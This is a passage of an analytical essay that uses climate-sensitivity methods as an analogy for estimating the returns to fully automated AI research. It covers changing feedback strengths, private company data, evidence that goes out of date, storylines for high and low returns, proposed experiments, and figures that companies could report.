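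Ancient climates are not direct observations of the target either. In the burst of warming about 56 million years ago, which Sherwood and colleagues left out of their Baseline, carbon dioxide rose from roughly 900 to 2,400 parts per million and the planet warmed by about 5 °C. The team had little basis for estimating how feedbacks in that world, which was already hot and had different geography, compared with today's. Even a large event can be of little use if nobody knows how to convert it to the target. The team added an uncertainty of 0.5 W/m² per degree to Λ to account for the difference, and admitted the figure was arbitrary.

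AI research has partial analogues. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips have long helped engineers design the next chips, although people still did most of the work. They also describe an automated system that came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper on the results. Reviewers approved the paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

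A better analogue would be a small research problem that AI agents work on for months without human help, while someone records all the effort and every improvement. The contest to train a small language model quickly, which METR used to compare agents with people, could serve. Researchers could then estimate λ and β for a fully automated field, though they would still have to convert the result to the scale of leading models, whose training runs are far larger.

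### A value that may not stay the same

Climate sensitivity depends on the climate. *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse* combines a carbon dioxide record based on boron isotopes with new temperature estimates. It finds that sensitivity was higher in the warmest parts of the Eocene, a hot epoch that began about 56 million years ago, and declined as the planet cooled. The IPCC's old range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C is therefore unlikely to apply to such climates. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* calls this kind of variation a confounding factor in using ancient climates to estimate today's sensitivity. Making Λ more negative by 0.5, the difference that the 2020 team assumed for the coldest part of the ice age, would lower a sensitivity of 3.1 °C to 2.2 °C.

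The returns to research could change much more, because they must fall to zero if software reaches a limit. They could also change abruptly as AI systems take over different tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI systems can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5, a 1.98-fold gain. Further improvements save almost no computing power, because the first process still needs its 50 units. Some components also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as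 efficient. An estimate of r from early in a growth spurt would therefore be too high for the period that follows.

Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are most likely where researchers can check results with few resources, for example when they make finished models run faster. Work on better designs for new models may benefit less, because testing a design takes more resources.

Climate scientists dealt with a changing sensitivity by adopting a convention, the 150-year definition, which mostly excludes slower feedbacks. In the models the team used, the slow response of ice sheets and vegetation made Pliocene warming about 1.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Defining returns at fixed compute at the onset of full automation is a similar convention. It excludes a slower feedback, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

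In an extended model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, the total would be 1.1, and progress could accelerate even though software improvements alone would not sustain the acceleration. Low returns with compute held fixed therefore do not rule out acceleration over the longer time it takes to build data centres.

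A convention makes estimates comparable, but it is less useful if the value being estimated changes quickly. Climate sensitivity helps predict warming over a century. But in Forethought's model, returns that start at 1.2 fall below 1 after roughly three to nine doublings of software quality, which would take between 15 and 40 months if each doubling took 4.5 months.

### Private data

Nicholas Lewis could rework the climate assessment because its equations and inputs were public, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from doing the same with METR's study of the company. Chan and colleagues write that companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automated without anyone outside noticing.

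The companies also have an interest in the answer. Evidence of rapid acceleration might attract investors, and evidence of a slowdown might discourage regulation, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict. Some researchers who assess the evidence work for these companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. They may have information that outsiders lack, but readers cannot check it.

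Companies could release much of the necessary information without revealing their research. Cunningham and colleagues mainly need growth rates and shares of spending. A company could, for example, publish the growth of its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending quadrupled while prices fell by 20% on average, research input grew fivefold (4/0.8). No existing price index suits AI research, because computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages do not. Each company would have to build its own index.

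Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports to regulators and independent auditors. Current rules either do not adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research or do not specify what to report. Outside experts could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. These arrangements would improve the estimates of people with access to the data, but nobody else could repeat the calculation unless the companies also published the inputs.

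### Evidence that goes out of date

Evidence about AI can lose its relevance in months, whereas measurements of an ice core stay relevant for decades. Sherwood and Forest reviewed the 2020 and 2021 climate ranges a few years later and found them still approximately valid. In AI, Chan and colleagues report that the length of tasks systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. A study of how much an AI system helps researchers may therefore describe an obsolete system by the time it is published.

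Rapid change also produces new evidence quickly. Earth took about 140 years to warm by 1 °C, whereas AI software doubles in quality within months. Once AI systems do all the research, observers could measure whether each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows what they would find under three sets of assumptions, if computing power stayed constant and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

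| Returns | λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 months | 4.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.5 months | 6.1 months | 8.2 months |

The first and last cases would be easy to tell apart within about a year. The middle case would be hard to distinguish from steady growth, because the third doubling is only about ten days shorter than the first and existing estimates of software progress are much less precise than that. If the company added chips during the same months, observers would also have to remove the effect of those chips.

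Timing the doublings can detect acceleration or a slowdown only after it has begun. For earlier warning, Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeatedly estimating the strength of the feedback loop and projecting when it might exceed 1. They consider this arguably the most important empirical task in the field. The projection would depend on the unmeasured links in the loop, but each new generation of AI would provide another data point.

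### What high returns would require

The climate storylines do not depend on a physical law or a long record, so they transfer more easily than the probability calculation. Here, "high" means fixed-compute returns of at least 2, and "low" means 0.5 or less. Before corrections, the combined estimate of r had a median of 1.43. The corrections would together have to raise it by about 40% to reach 2, or reduce it by about two thirds to reach 0.5.

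| Subject | Requirement for high returns | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Extra researchers can make up for most of the missing computing power | Adding many AI researchers without more chips hardly speeds up progress |
| Data | AI systems can create or find the training data that their successors need | Progress stalls unless people keep supplying new data |
| Scale dependence | Algorithms keep improving even if training runs stop growing | AI researchers quickly run out of improvements for training runs of a fixed size |
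| Parallel work | A vastly larger workforce can share problems without much duplication or waiting | Progress stops rising after the first few dozen researchers |

High returns require all four requirements to hold at least roughly, because the corrections multiply. A severe failure in one would lower the returns unless another correction, such as the extra value of more capable researchers, made up for it. If each requirement had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 41%. In practice the requirements are linked, which makes that chance higher. For example, if small experiments reliably predict what works in large training runs, computing power limits research less and researchers can find scale-dependent improvements more easily.

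The storyline also has to explain the evidence against it. The estimate from OpenAI's staff and chips is only 0.32 after the discount for limited computing power. AI agents in the training contest also became less cost-effective than people after at most a few thousand dollars of spending. A defender of high returns could answer that company budgets understate what labour contributes, and that those agents were too weak to represent full automation. Either answer could be right, but each needs its own evidence.

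### What low returns would require

| Subject | Condition that could produce low returns | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models | Small, cheap experiments keep identifying the changes that work in the largest models |
| Data | Past gains came mainly from new human data, which AI systems cannot replace | New algorithms still bring most of the gains when the data stay the same |
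| Scale dependence | Better algorithms help mainly because training runs keep growing | Algorithms improve about as fast for training runs of a fixed size |
| Parallel work | Most research steps have to wait for earlier ones | Large groups of AI researchers solve problems almost proportionally faster |

One severe condition could be enough to produce the low storyline, and so could several moderate ones. For example, multiplying 1.43 by two corrections of 0.6 gives about 0.5. To reject the low storyline, researchers would therefore have to show that no single condition is severe and that their combined effect is not large enough either. In the climate assessment, by contrast, both extremes required something unexpected in all three lines of evidence.

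Some evidence is also hard to reconcile with low returns. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Forethought also sees no sign of the slowdown it would expect if experiments close to the size of the largest models were essential. Returns could still be low if the faster progress came from one unusually productive training method or a one-time gain from automation. Current evidence does not rule out either explanation, so both storylines remain possible.

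### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Suppose r is 1.43, greater capability doubles the returns, and the other corrections cancel out. Labour's share of research input would then have to be at least 70% for returns to be high, and no more than about 17% for returns to be low. If λ is 0.6 and the simple Cobb–Douglas formula holds, the experiment's results would differ greatly between these two cases.

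| Change in resources | Speed of progress if labour's share is 70% | Speed of progress if labour's share is 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour and twice the compute | 1.52 times | 1.52 times |
| Twice the labour, same compute | 1.34 times | 1.07 times |
| A hundred times the labour, same compute | 6.9 times | 1.6 times |

A company could hardly give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could use AI agents instead. Intermediate trials with two, ten and thirty times the labour would show whether labour's share falls as the workforce grows. The agents would have to be good enough at the whole task, or the trial would measure their weaknesses rather than the shortage of computing power.

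Algorithms and data change together in published models, so Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the contribution of data with controlled experiments instead of statistical comparisons of those models. A simple experiment would train an old and a new algorithm, each on old and new data. If the new algorithm alone cut the necessary computing power fourfold, the new data alone cut it twofold, and both together cut it eightfold, algorithms would account for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Whitfill say an intelligence explosion could be less likely if most software progress comes from better data.

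How much a shortage of data would limit automated AI research depends on where the data come from. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. They think filtering the text for initial training may be a one-time gain, but that AI systems could help produce data for later stages. Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research can also be checked quickly, so a shortage of human data might limit automated AI research less than it limits AI in fields such as biology.

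Measuring scale dependence requires two kinds of test. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several training scales, which would show how much of the past gain depended on growth. Developers chose their past methods while training runs were growing, so in a second test AI agents would try to improve runs of a fixed size over many rounds. Researchers could then try the resulting methods at larger scales. However, Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a test at the scale of the leading models needs as much computing power as a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it.

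An experimenter could measure the limits of parallel work by comparing one agent working for 100 days with 100 agents working for one day. Total effort would be the same, so the size of the single agent's advantage would show how much progress depends on doing things in sequence. Repeating the test with larger groups would show how quickly that advantage grows. Cunningham and colleagues also want measurements of the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams working on real training problems. If mixed teams keep progressing after agents alone have stopped, the agents were limited by their own ability rather than by the problem.

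### Figures that companies could report

Experiments would improve the corrections, but the historical estimates of r also need better data. Cunningham and colleagues say the most important data gaps are how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending is divided among its inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior employees. Chan and colleagues also propose reporting how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI researchers.

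That division could change the estimate of r considerably. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI grew 100-fold in six months. If the AI workforce grew by the same factor, its continuous growth rate was 9.2 a year (2 × ln 100). Ho and Whitfill's figures for staff and other computing power give a combined rate of 1.15. If AI labour accounted for an average of 1% of research spending, total input would have grown at

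0.99 × 1.15 + 0.01 × 9.2 ≈ 1.23

If software quality tripled each year, r would be about 0.89. If AI labour also accounted for 10% of spending, total input would have grown at a rate of 1.96, and r would be 0.56. Faster software progress during those six months would raise both values, so a company would have to report its inputs and its progress for the same period.
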